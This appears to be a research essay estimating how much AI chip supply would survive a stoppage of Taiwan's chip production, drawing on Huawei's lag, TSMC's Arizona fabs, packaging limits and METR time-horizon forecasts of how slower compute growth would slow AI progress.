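Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, predicted that a cluster planned for 2026 would remain the world's most powerful of its kind for years (Fortune, 2025). The cluster links 8,192 chips, but data moving between distant chips shares connections with other traffic, so the cluster works well only if the software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips. Huawei also plans to stack processors on top of each other in its AI chips from 2030, but Nvidia reportedly plans to do so in 2028, with denser processors. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

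Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with as much compute as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in compute. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, also gets 4% for 2026, using a deliberately high guess of two million Huawei chips. It expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubles its production, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly. Huawei can't meet demand in China and has put off selling its AI chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

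The shortage shows in China's data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, is running the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated how much power its computers could use from the number and size of the cooling units visible on each building in satellite images, and worked out which chips were probably inside from Huawei's sales at the time.

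Horinger has about 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or anywhere from 3% to 12% given the range. Comparing two sites is a crude way to compare countries, since a country could spread its chips over many smaller sites. But China does not seem to be short of buildings or power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, more than two-fifths of the American figure of 56.

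### Building models on Chinese chips

Chinese AI companies already use Huawei's chips widely to serve customers. DeepSeek announced on 1 December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend chips were handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). It also released the software it uses to do this, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), so other companies can now copy its methods.

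Training has gone less well. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In a leaked conversation with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company could use about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is about 10,000 H100 equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million at the end of 2025, although DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips. Cunningham calculates that the Huawei chips could serve DeepSeek's paying customers and do much of the later training, when a model mostly practises on problems. He found no proof that DeepSeek ran the expensive first stage of V4's training on them.

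The delivery company Meituan reported in June that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that the final training run took about 33 days on chips similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. LongCat 2.0 was much weaker than the best American models, at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

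Labs without TSMC's chips can still do large training runs, but much more slowly. Cunningham estimates that training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, but five days on the same number of B300s. The delay to the final run may not matter much by itself, but slower chips also delay a lab's experiments, and the final run may use only a fifth or less of a project's compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

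### How far behind Chinese models are

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, estimates that the American lead was three to six months until recently and is stretching to nine as the United States tightens its restrictions. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier already, citing the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. These are commentators' judgements and depend on which tasks they have in mind, but few people would put the gap at more than a year.

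If the pace of AI depended only on the number of chips in each country, the delay would be longer, and the best Chinese models would be about two years behind. The United States has about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, and China has about 10%. The world's total grows 2.6-fold a year, so this sevenfold difference equals about two years of growth.

Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the leaders with a small share of the chips, partly by designing models that need less compute. K3, for example, uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text it processes. People who expect AI to keep advancing after a stoppage could take this as support for their view, but Chinese developers have also had several kinds of help that would not be available then.

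### Why China is an imperfect test

Many of Huawei's chips were not fully Chinese. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the restrictions on memory took effect. Its figures for 2026 suggest that about two-fifths of the compute in Huawei's new chips still depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory. (The smuggling estimate is speculative. It comes from unexplained jumps in the sales of two Samsung distributors.)

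Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented from data centres abroad. China's 10% share excludes the rented chips, so Chinese developers' compute is less than two years behind.

The most important help may be the American models themselves. A company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and so skip much of the expensive trial and error. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so it would not help the leading labs if a stoppage cut off their supply of new chips.

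China has also had time to prepare. Huawei lost TSMC in 2020 and has spent six years redesigning its chips and software, with strong government support. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would not give Nvidia that time.

In other ways, China's position is worse than the rest of the world's would be without TSMC. Companies elsewhere would keep access to ASML's best machines, Korean and American HBM, and Nvidia's designs and software. Memory matters most, because a lack of HBM currently limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's fabs do. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that it would reach about 11% if it also had ten times that amount of smuggled HBM, assuming that SMIC could make enough processors. The higher figure is a better guide to what losing TSMC alone would do to a country, though it still includes the effect of losing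 ASML's best machines.

China's small output is therefore weak evidence that other countries would do as badly without Taiwan, and its good models are weak evidence that frontier AI would keep advancing without new chips. A better test is about to begin, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of memory to run out in 2026, the grace period for rented chips ends in February 2027, and Parekh reports that American labs are trying to block distillation. If the best Chinese models are still within a year of the American ones at the end of 2027, AI progress probably depends less on new chips than the compute figures suggest. If the gap has grown to two years or more, the controls have probably worked, though it will be hard to tell whether the loss of chips or the end of distillation set Chinese labs back more.

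## How much chip supply would survive and how fast it could be replaced

If Taiwan stopped producing, the rest of the world would start from a better position than China did, because TSMC already makes Nvidia processors in Arizona. But those processors have been going to Taiwan for packaging, so very few finished AI chips would be available at first.

### What fabs outside Taiwan make now

TSMC has one working advanced fab in the United States, in Phoenix. According to GeekRadar, it has made chips in volume on a 4 nm process since late 2024. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. More than 3,500 people now work for TSMC in Arizona, though they can still get help from Taiwan.

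TSMC does not publish the fab's output. When it announced the fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month, and it still describes the goal for the whole campus only as "tens of thousands". Apple probably takes a large part of the output. GeekRadar reports that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If these were all one-square-centimetre phone processors, they would take nearly 15,000 wafers a month, at about 570 working chips per wafer. Some are smaller chips for watches, so Apple probably uses fewer wafers than that.

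In a stoppage, TSMC could use Apple's wafers for AI. A wafer holds about 60 processors of the size used in Nvidia's B300, and each B300 needs two. If two-thirds of the processors work, one wafer is enough for 20 B300s, which do about as many 8-bit calculations as 50 H100s. The figures from Chiam and colleagues for Rubin, which also has two large processors, imply only about six GPUs per wafer, perhaps because they allow for the other chips in each server. Six B300s would equal 15 H100s. At 20,000 wafers a month, the fab could therefore make between 3.6 million and 12 million H100 equivalents a year if it made nothing else, or 11–36% of the roughly 33 million that companies bought in 2026.

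No other fab outside Taiwan could do this soon. TrendForce describes TSMC's working fab in Kumamoto, Japan, as a "specialty" fab, and it makes products such as image sensors on much older processes. The 3 nm fab next to it should start production in 2028.

Samsung has advanced fabs in South Korea, which had 31% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2022. But Samsung's foundry sales in 2025 were $12.6 billion for chips of every kind, while TSMC's were roughly $90 billion for chips at 7 nm and below. Even if two-thirds of Samsung's sales came from advanced chips, those sales would be less than a tenth of TSMC's. Nvidia's annual report names Samsung as one of its foundries, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), but Samsung would need new designs before it could make Nvidia's main AI chips, because those were designed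 for TSMC's processes.

Samsung also has hopes for Taylor, Texas, where it once promised to spend $45 billion on two factories. Mickle reports that the plant had no customers until July 2025, when Tesla ordered chips there. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted the deal partly because he worried about an attack on Taiwan.

Intel began making its own laptop processors on its newest process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025. The process roughly rivals TSMC's 2 nm, and Intel can run it without Taiwan's fabs. But Intel has little experience making chips for other companies, and TSMC made its Gaudi 3 AI chip. By early 2026 Nvidia had invested $5 billion in Intel and Apple was holding all-day meetings with its engineers, according to Mickle. Neither had yet placed a large order with Intel for advanced chips.

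### What the $265 billion is for

TSMC's plans for Arizona are much bigger than what it has built. It promised $12 billion in 2020 and raised this to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. President Trump's figure of $365 billion counted the last increase twice, because Wei had mentioned it again at the December ceremony, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

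TSMC's Arizona plan calls for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Only one is producing chips. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC would start moving machines into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and that it was preparing the site for the fourth.

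Most of the rest has no schedule. When asked for one in July, Wei said TSMC had a plan but the timing would depend on the market and customer demand, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Even the earlier $165 billion plan scheduled construction beyond 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The $265 billion would therefore make almost no difference if a stoppage came in the next year or so.

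### Why an Arizona wafer is not yet an AI chip

A Blackwell processor made in Phoenix cannot be used for training until a packaging plant joins it to its memory, and that step will not be available in the United States for at least another year. TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun early construction of its first packaging plant in Phoenix, but it has not announced which chips the plant will package or when. The American company Amkor may start before TSMC. It agreed in 2024 to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona, broke ground on a plant there in October 2025, and planned to start production in early 2028.

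Until then, the main alternatives are Amkor's lines in South Korea, Samsung's own lines, and Intel's plants in New Mexico and Malaysia. Intel's method, EMIB, connects chips with small silicon bridges set into the base, instead of a full sheet of wiring under them. In July, Wei welcomed the newest version, EMIB-T, telling analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and that a rival's packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers. To have Intel package a processor designed for CoWoS, a customer's engineers would have to change the layout of the connections and test the result.

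Money is a smaller obstacle for packaging than for fabs. TSMC plans to spend 10–20% of its 2026 budget, or $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. That is less than the cost of one advanced fab. But TSMC is building much of its new packaging capacity in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in Taibao, a city in Chiayi county.

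Several other parts come at least partly from the island:

- **Substrates.** The finished package sits on a small circuit board with many layers. Japan's Ibiden is a leading supplier, but Taiwan's Unimicron is another.
- **Memory.** Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan. SK Hynix makes its memory in South Korea, but uses a TSMC chip at the bottom of each stack in the newest generation, HBM4.
- **Central processors.** AI servers need ordinary processors as well as GPUs, and Wei said in July that almost all the companies designing them were TSMC customers. Intel's server chips are the obvious substitute. AMD has also tested its fifth-generation server processors in Phoenix.
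- **Server assembly.** Nvidia's annual report lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors. The first two are Taiwanese, though they also have factories in North America.
- **Control chips.** The Taiwanese company Aspeed supplies most of the small chips that let operators start and monitor servers remotely.

Any of these could delay servers for months, but most have suppliers elsewhere or use older processes that many fabs can run. AI companies would also need far fewer of them, because they would have far fewer processors. Advanced packaging is the more serious problem, since TSMC does about 90% of it for AI chips and ASE, also Taiwanese, does some of the rest.

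### The share that would survive at once

The table gives rough estimates for the first six months of a stoppage beginning at the end of 2026. They assume that 5,000 to 10,000 of Arizona's monthly wafers already go to AI processors, which is a guess based on how much capacity Apple seems to leave unused.

| Stage | Share of 2026 output that would continue | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors from TSMC Arizona | 3–18% | Nvidia's share of the fab, and chips per wafer |
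| AI processors from Samsung and Intel | 0–2% | How many designs are ready |
| AI processors from Chinese fabs | about 3% | Supply of memory |
| High-bandwidth memory | 70–90% | TSMC's part in HBM4 |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | 2–10% | How much of the non-TSMC share is outside Taiwan |
| **Finished AI chips for buyers outside China** | **2–10%** | Packaging |

The last row is lower than Arizona's wafer output alone would allow, because packaging capacity would run out first. In an emergency, adding packaging capacity would therefore raise the supply of AI chips sooner than building another fab. If the plants in South Korea, Malaysia and the United States could package every processor from Arizona, and Apple gave up its wafers, the surviving share could reach 11–36%. Reaching that share would take many months even with the packaging in place, because an advanced wafer spends 14 to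 20 weeks in the fab.

Until about the middle of 2027, companies could keep installing chips that TSMC had already delivered. Data centres take three to six months to install new chips, and sales grew quickly through 2026, so roughly 11–20 million H100 equivalents have probably been sold but are not yet running. Some of these would still be with assemblers in Taiwan, however, and might never leave.

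Larger stockpiles are unlikely. McKinsey found in 2022 that many big technology companies had enough chips for several months, but that covered chips of all kinds. AI chips are now so scarce that buyers install them as soon as they can. TSMC also discourages hoarding, and it checks data centres partly to make sure that customers won't put its chips into storage. 张 reports that TSMC itself held 82 days of inventory at the end of September, but that includes unfinished wafers, and most of it is presumably in Taiwan.

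### How long recent fabs took to build

TSMC's own projects are the best guide to how quickly anyone could replace the lost output.

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first (4 nm) | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Kumamoto, first (specialty) | April 2022 | Late 2024 | About 2½ years |
| Arizona, second (3 nm) | By December 2022 | Q3 2027 (plan) | About 4¾ years |
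| Arizona, third (2 nm) | April 2025 | By 2030 (plan) | Up to 5 years |
| Kumamoto, second (3 nm) | 2025 | 2028 (plan) | About 3 years |
| Tainan, further 3 nm fab | Announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 (plan) | Under 2 years |

The second Arizona fab makes construction look slower than it has to be. TSMC (2022) planned to start production there in 2026. It later delayed this to 2028, then moved the date up because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was complete in 2025, but TSMC did not start installing machines until late 2026, a year's wait that it would avoid in an emergency.

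The final stage could also go faster than it did the first time. TSMC took about two years to reach volume production after installing its first machines in Arizona in December 2022, and it hopes to take less than a year at the second fab. Once the machines are in, qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. TSMC's target for the third quarter of 2027 therefore leaves little room for delay.

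New fabs outside Taiwan could probably reach volume production in about three years if governments sped up permits and customers paid in advance. Two years looks possible only in Taiwan, where TSMC's suppliers and most experienced builders are close by.

The COVID-era chip shortage also suggests three years is realistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use it to show how slowly the industry adds capacity. Carmakers began to run short of chips in 2020, TSMC promised to spend $100 billion on new fabs over three years, and Intel's chief executive still expected shortages to last into 2024. All this happened while Taiwan's fabs were running and their engineers were at work.

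### Where the replacement times come from

People have estimated that replacing TSMC would take 20 months, three years, a decade or 15 years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what would need replacing.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, but it doesn't give the assumptions behind that figure. Catching up in technology is easier than replacing TSMC's output, since a company could match TSMC's best process in one small fab. Twenty months is a reasonable estimate of how long a second foundry would need to deliver its first good AI chips. For example, Nvidia might need 15 months to redesign a GPU for Samsung and test it, and Samsung might need five more to make and package the first batch. There would not be many of these chips, because Samsung would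 be making them with its existing fabs, machines and staff.

An expert quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* warned that one well-placed missile could make it impossible to get a new iPhone for three years. That estimate is for damage to one site, presumably with TSMC's engineers alive and free to rebuild, and it is close to how long TSMC takes to build a fab abroad. Losing the whole island would be worse, because many companies would be trying to build fabs at once and competing for the same machines and technicians.

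Wei gives a longer figure, about five years. He told analysts in July that an unhappy customer cannot easily switch manufacturing technologies, because it has to understand the new process, make test chips, design a product and wait while the foundry prepares capacity and increases output. He was explaining why TSMC had little to fear from Samsung and Intel, so he had reason to choose a high number. His figure also includes work that would already be done in a stoppage. Nvidia would not need to redesign Blackwell for Arizona, and Samsung's current processes already exist. The figure is a better estimate of how long a customer would need to move a future product in ordinary times.

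In estimating a decade, Breckenfeld assumes that TSMC's engineers are out of reach and that others have to rediscover their methods. That assumption was more convincing in 2022 than it is now that the staff in Phoenix run a 4 nm process at Taiwanese yields and will soon have a 3 nm one. His worry still holds for 2 nm and later processes, because TSMC develops them in Taiwan. Wei said that TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and ramp it up, even with all its people. Samsung and Intel have comparable processes of their own, but they would have to improve the yields mostly by themselves.

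The longest specific estimate, Schneider and Prasad's 15 years, is for replacing Taiwan's entire industry, which would cost trillions of dollars. AI companies need only a small part of that industry. At 15 to 50 H100 equivalents per wafer, making all the AI chips sold in 2026 would take 55,000 to 183,000 wafers a month, the output of two to five large fabs. These would cost perhaps $40–100 billion, much less than companies spend on AI chips and data centres in a year. Phone and car makers would want new fabs too, but governments could prioritise AI chips.

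The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War* goes further and predicts that the United States will rely on Taiwan "for decades", because rivals have failed to catch TSMC, which invests over $30 billion a year. That makes sense while TSMC keeps improving. But a long stoppage would largely halt its progress in Taiwan, and competitors would then be trying to match technology that was barely advancing.

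The supply of machines to new fabs outside Taiwan might also improve, because they would no longer have to compete with the largest buyer. TSMC has ordered machines for many of its 13 planned plants in Taiwan, and in a stoppage the manufacturers could send those machines to Arizona, South Korea and Japan instead. However, ASML could not produce machines any faster, and might lose some electronic parts it gets from Taiwan.

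The next table combines these estimates, assuming that the Arizona fabs can run without help from Taiwan, that AI gets their wafers first, and that governments pay for new fabs immediately. The second Arizona fab makes a large difference. If it processed 20,000 wafers a month and made six Rubins from each, it would produce about 11.5 million H100 equivalents a year, or 35% of 2026 sales.

| Time after the stoppage | Main source of new chips | Yearly output compared with 2026 |
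|---|---|---|
| First six months | Arizona's existing AI wafers | 2–10% |
| One year | Arizona's first fab, mostly switched to AI | 5–20% |
| Two to three years | Arizona's second fab and new designs at Samsung | 30–80% |
| Three to five years | New fabs | 100% |

Returning to 2026 output would still leave AI companies far short of what they would otherwise have bought. After three years, sales would have been almost 16 times as high if they had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and nearly six times as high at 1.8-fold a year. Two forecasters who agree about the fabs' future output may therefore disagree about the damage. One may expect recovery in four years because she compares output with its 2026 level, while another expects damage to last a decade because he compares it with what the fabs would have produced without the disruption.

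The least certain assumption is that TSMC's Arizona site can operate without help from Taiwan. TSMC has never had to run the site without its headquarters, and engineers from Taiwan have often travelled there to fix problems. If yields fell badly and nobody in Phoenix could restore them, most early supply would have to come from Samsung and Intel, and the recovery could take several years longer. TSMC's engineers in Taiwan would probably be available to help after an earthquake, and they could also help during a blockade if phone and internet links stayed open.

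### Why customers would not pay for a second source

American officials warned chip buyers about the danger years ago, and it would be smaller now if the buyers had acted. Mickle reports that the White House gave semiconductor executives a classified briefing in 2021. In July 2023, the heads of the CIA and US national intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move on Taiwan in 2027. Apple's Tim Cook later told officials that he slept "with one eye open". The companies still placed no significant new orders for American chips.

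Executives told Mickle that American chips cost over 25% more, because of materials, labour and permits. The chips were also a generation behind. The extra cost matters a lot to a phone maker like Apple, but much less to Nvidia. If a wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and $25,000 in Arizona, the difference adds about $9 to each phone processor, and Apple sells over 200 million phones a year. A wafer yields six to 20 GPUs, so the same difference adds $250–830 to each GPU, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia's reluctance probably had more to do with using the best process and avoiding a second set of designs.

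Bill Wiseman, who helps lead McKinsey's semiconductor practice, gave Mickle another explanation. Executives think "if we're screwed, everyone else is screwed", so nobody wants to be the only company paying for safety. A company with the only working supply during a stoppage could make a fortune, but investors would punish it for higher costs every year, and the reward might never come. The company's government might also take the chips in a crisis.

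The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered about $50 billion for fabs and other chip work in the United States, but subsidies did not solve this problem because they could not make anyone buy the chips. TSMC found enough buyers for three Arizona fabs but not for the three more it was considering. Samsung and Intel found almost none, and the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion, partly because they lacked customers.

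### What tariffs and the 2026 agreement changed

In early 2025, according to Mickle, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he planned tariffs on semiconductors, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Wei to either run Intel's factories or build more of his own in the United States. Wei and Huang agreed that Nvidia would buy more chips from Arizona and that TSMC would use the orders to justify more fabs. TSMC announced its extra $100 billion in March.

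In September Lutnick told chip executives to buy half their semiconductors from American plants or pay a 100% tariff. He then used the same threat in talks with Taiwan. The January 2026 agreement lets Taiwanese chip companies avoid some tariffs if they plan to produce in the United States. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes another $250 billion as "additional Taiwan investment", but Mickle calls it credit guarantees. A guarantee only makes it easier for companies to borrow, so they may never spend the second $250 billion on factories.

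Tariffs only partly explain TSMC's expansion in Arizona. By 2026 AI companies wanted more chips than all of TSMC's fabs could make, so a fab in Arizona no longer had trouble finding buyers. Wei said the July increase was meant to meet strong demand from American customers, while the Commerce Department presented it as a result of the January agreement. Both probably played a part. The shortage explains why TSMC is building so much, and the tariffs help explain why it is building so much of it in Arizona, where costs are higher. TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, which it can easily afford with a margin of about 66%.

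This construction may barely change the American share of the world's chip production. The industry association SEMI expects companies to spend $200 billion on US chip plants through 2030 and raise capacity by 50%. Mickle reports that the country would still make only about 10% of the world's semiconductors in 2030, about the same as in 2020, because other countries are building too. The American share of advanced chips should grow faster. Once TSMC has built all the fabs it has announced, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to move to the United States.

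### Keeping the newest processes in Taiwan

Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first. TSMC began 3 nm production in Taiwan in late 2022 and plans to start in Arizona almost five years later. Its 2 nm process has been in volume production in Taiwan since late 2025, and TSMC has promised to bring it to Arizona by the end of the decade.

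Taiwan has good reasons for the rule. It keeps the best-paid work at home, and many Taiwanese think other countries will defend the island only as long as they need its chips. In a war game by the Center for a New American Security, the team playing the United States tried to negotiate with the team playing Taiwan to build advanced fabs abroad. The talks failed and damaged relations, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. The think tank advised American officials not to expect much from such talks. Taiwan has since agreed to far more building abroad than the game suggested, but it has kept its lead at the newest nodes.

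For AI, the delay matters more now than it did a year ago. Arizona's 4 nm process was good enough for Blackwell, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2025. Nvidia has since moved to 3 nm with Rubin, which does about three times as many 8-bit calculations per second as a B300. If a stoppage began today, Arizona could make only the older chip. By early 2028 it should be able to make both, and Amkor could package some of them there if it keeps to its schedule. A stoppage in 2029 might then leave 20–40% of the world's AI chip production running, depending on how much capacity TSMC adds in Taiwan in the meantime.

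## How much AI progress depends on new chips

A stoppage at the end of 2026 would leave AI companies with far fewer new chips for two or three years, even if TSMC's Arizona fabs ran well without help from Taiwan. Whether AI would keep improving in the meantime depends on what has driven its progress so far. Labs have trained models with more compute and found better methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell how far the methods would have come without the extra compute.

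*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

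### Why slower compute growth would slow AI

The forecast is based on two equations. One is *Y* = *F*(*AC*), where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *A* is how efficiently the lab's methods use that compute. If a new method lets a lab train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* doubles. Forecasters call the product *AC* "effective compute". *F* is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon, and Whitfill and colleagues assume only that it is smooth.

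The other equation describes how methods improve: d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. Here *E* is the compute a lab spends on experiments, *λ* is how much extra experiments help, and *β* is how much harder improvements become to find as the methods get better. Economists have used equations like this since the 1990s to explain how research drives economic growth.

The argument then takes five steps:

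1. Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. More experiments raise it, and better existing methods lower it.
2. Methods can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if *E* grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. *A* then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*, so if experimental compute grows half as fast, methods soon improve half as fast too.
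3. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of *A* plus that of *C*. If a lab always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, halving the growth of the total halves both.
4. Research compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. Under these equations, that means each doubling of effective compute multiplied the time horizon by the same factor.
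5. If this stays true, effective compute that doubles half as often makes the time horizon double half as often.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling effective compute raises the time horizon by about 37%. If that estimate is right, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year for the time horizon to double every seven months. If effective compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.7-fold a year (the square root of 14), the time horizon would double every 14 months.

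However, two trends that both rose steadily can't show that one caused the other. The number of AI researchers and the money invested in AI also grew exponentially. The causal claim comes from the second equation, in which experimental compute is the only thing that speeds up research.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

One part of the theory can be tested without waiting for a slowdown. If the methods stay the same and only training compute changes, a graph of time horizon against compute, with both axes logarithmic, should be a straight line with the same slope for every family of models.

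Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained most of the variation within each model family and benchmark, with an *R*² of 0.906 (a perfect fit would be 1).

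The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute needed to reach the same training error, which raised *R*² to 0.949. A curve that bends slightly downwards fits better still, with an *R*² of 0.972.

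This is decent evidence, though from only two model families, that more training compute improves models at a fairly steady rate. The developers' methods did not change within a family, so the test can't show whether better methods depend on experimental compute, which is the part of the theory that matters most in a stoppage.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's spending plans, as reported by The Information in September 2025. Under those plans, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The slower growth would delay the point at which a model completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029, on the old trend, to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

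Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need falls in the slow period. Suppose growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four. Diminishing returns would add to the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues used the line that bends downwards, the delay to one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

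Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, so a lack of money now looks less likely to cause such a slowdown soon. Chip production may become the limit instead. The leading labs have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a growing share of it, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend much more on total chip production within a few years. The time horizon may also be a less useful metric by then, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

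### If compute stopped growing suddenly

The forecast describes a gradual slowdown in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing and each dollar buys more computation as chips improve. In a stoppage, a lab's compute might stop growing within a year. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the period in which research adjusts to a new growth rate, because it lasts only months while compute is growing quickly. This adjustment would take much longer if compute stopped growing.

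Their equations can still give a rough answer. Suppose *β* is 1 and a lab's compute stays fixed. Its methods then improve by the same amount every year, instead of by the same percentage. If they had been improving 3.5-fold a year, they would be about 4.8 times as efficient after three years, compared with 43 times on the old trend. The time horizon would double once in those three years instead of five times. With *β* from 0.5 to 2, the horizon would grow 1.6-fold to 2.6-fold.

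A lab with a fixed stock of chips could make faster progress for a while by moving chips from customers to research or by training for longer. But if experimental compute is the only source of better methods, AI progress would still slow sharply within the first year.

### How much progress came from better algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, which closely matches an earlier estimate made by a different method. Their estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold. If the central figure is right, training compute must have grown about fourfold a year to produce the 14-fold growth in effective compute, so compute and algorithms contributed about equally. *AI 2027* also estimated that better algorithms accounted for about half of AI progress.

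In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a stoppage slows both the half of progress that comes from compute and the half that comes from better methods. This is because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require compute. If they found them by thinking alone, a stoppage would remove only the first half.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that algorithmic progress is separate from growth in compute. Some methods save more compute on large models than on small ones. If a method saves nothing on a small model and 90% on a very large one, a lab that adopts it and trains a larger model every year will measure rising efficiency every year, even if it invents nothing else. Much of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress may be of this kind, in which case it would stop when models stopped growing. The measured rate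 also depends heavily on which older model researchers use for comparison.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show how hard it is to separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, the best fit was separate trends for reasoning and other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. This difference doesn't fit the steady growth that Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Reasoning is a better method, but labs got these results partly by using more compute for each answer and for training on practice problems, so a better method can increase the demand for chips.

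### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

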